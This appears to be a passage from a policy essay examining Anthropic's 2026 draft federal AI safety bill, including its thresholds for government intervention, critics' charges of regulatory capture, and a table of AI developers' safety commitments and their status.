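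In October, however, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. In return, it would override state rules on much the same subjects, including parts of SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had endorsed.

The argument was mostly about who could stop a dangerous model. Under the draft bill, only the Department of Commerce could try, by asking a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that the government would have to prove that nothing milder would work, and that an order would expire after 45 days. The judge would have to consider how stopping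 the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of letting the model run.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects mainly to the numbers in the threshold, which Anthropic did not invent. SB 53 uses the same numbers, and so did the bipartisan draft that House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But SB 53 uses the threshold to define the risks that developers must assess and must not mislead people about. A threshold that is reasonable for what a company must report may be much too high for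 deciding when anyone may intervene.

#### Anthropic's explanation

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints much of his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the policy proposals Anthropic published in June written as a bill. He said some members of Congress would not pass an AI law unless it limited the states, so anyone who wanted a law had to deal with that. He defended a demanding test for stopping models because the government could abuse that power, but agreed that the test must not be so strict that nobody ever used it. He also promised to rewrite the section on state laws and thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

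The draft doesn't flatly contradict what Anthropic said in June, since the company had always accepted that a strong federal law could replace state ones. It is less clear whether this draft is strong enough. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. But he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, especially on emergency shutdowns and the government's power to write new rules. Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better on security and on models that escape control.

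By the end of November Amodei was asking for much more. He wrote in an essay that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, and that regulators should be able to block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. Either the criticism changed Anthropic's position, or the company had told the public and Congress different things. Its next draft bill would help show which, but the essay didn't include one.

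Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. That increase alone doesn't show whether the company's safety promises change what it does, because a company can lobby for strict rules or against them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions this accusation as one response to Anthropic's calls for regulation.

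One version of the charge is that Anthropic wants strict rules because small competitors couldn't afford them. Suppose testing, auditing and reporting cost every developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while one with revenue of $500 million would spend 10%. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the June proposals cover a developer only if its models are very large and it has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A small start-up would therefore be exempt, but a well-funded newcomer would have the same duties as Anthropic with much less income.

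A compulsory wait could also benefit the leading company, because its closest rivals would have to wait too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. Amodei's best answer is that a voluntary wait puts only the company that adopts it at a disadvantage, which is why he wants a law. Both can be right, because a law can protect the public as well as the market leader.

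The October draft supports a different version of the charge, that Anthropic wanted weak rules to protect itself from the government. A bill that makes it hard to stop any model does little to burden competitors. Mowshowitz complains in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone.

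Anthropic had grounds for that fear. The Pentagon had banned it in February, and the forced suspension followed in June. Wiblin sympathises, but replies that a company worried about a hostile president could have left more power with the states, or let state attorneys general ask the same court to stop a model. Anthropic's draft instead gave that power to a member of the president's cabinet. It also listed a ban on states halting models, although Wiblin notes that a drafting error left this clause without effect. These terms are the strongest evidence against the idea that Anthropic was only guarding against abuse. Cimino's explanation that Congress would demand limits on the states accounts for some of them, but not for why Anthropic offered those limits in its first draft.

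### The promises and their present state

| Promise or act | Cost to the developer | Can outsiders verify it? | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Low for publishing documents, higher for security | Only what companies publish | Never cancelled; average score 53% at the end of 2024 |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for alignment, 2023 | High if kept | No, without usage figures | Apparently broken; team dissolved in 2024 |
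| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, revised 2025 | Testing, and possible delays | Partly, through published results | Weaker in places; team reportedly closed |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are inadequate | None until triggered, then very high | Partly, against a published standard | Removed in February 2026 |
| OpenAI: training pauses, 2026 | Lost training time | Hardly | First over; OpenAI decides when to end the second |
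| OpenAI: shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | A product launch | Yes for the launch, no for the test results | Release cancelled |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: evaluators with employee-like access | Staff time, and risk to trade secrets | Evaluators can say what they were refused | Begun, reportedly with less access than promised |
| White House accord, 2026 | Auditors and new controls | Depends on what auditors publish | Signed, but voluntary |
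| Anthropic: delayed training | At least six weeks | Partly, through its share filing | Training planned for January |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait | Two weeks of some research per model | Not yet | On trial |
| Anthropic: support for a strong federal law | Possible limits on its own models | Yes, once a bill is public | Draft under revision |

Anthropic could make two of these entries easier to check without revealing trade secrets. It could let an embedded evaluator publish the date pre-training starts, and it could log which research projects used a new model during its first 14 days.
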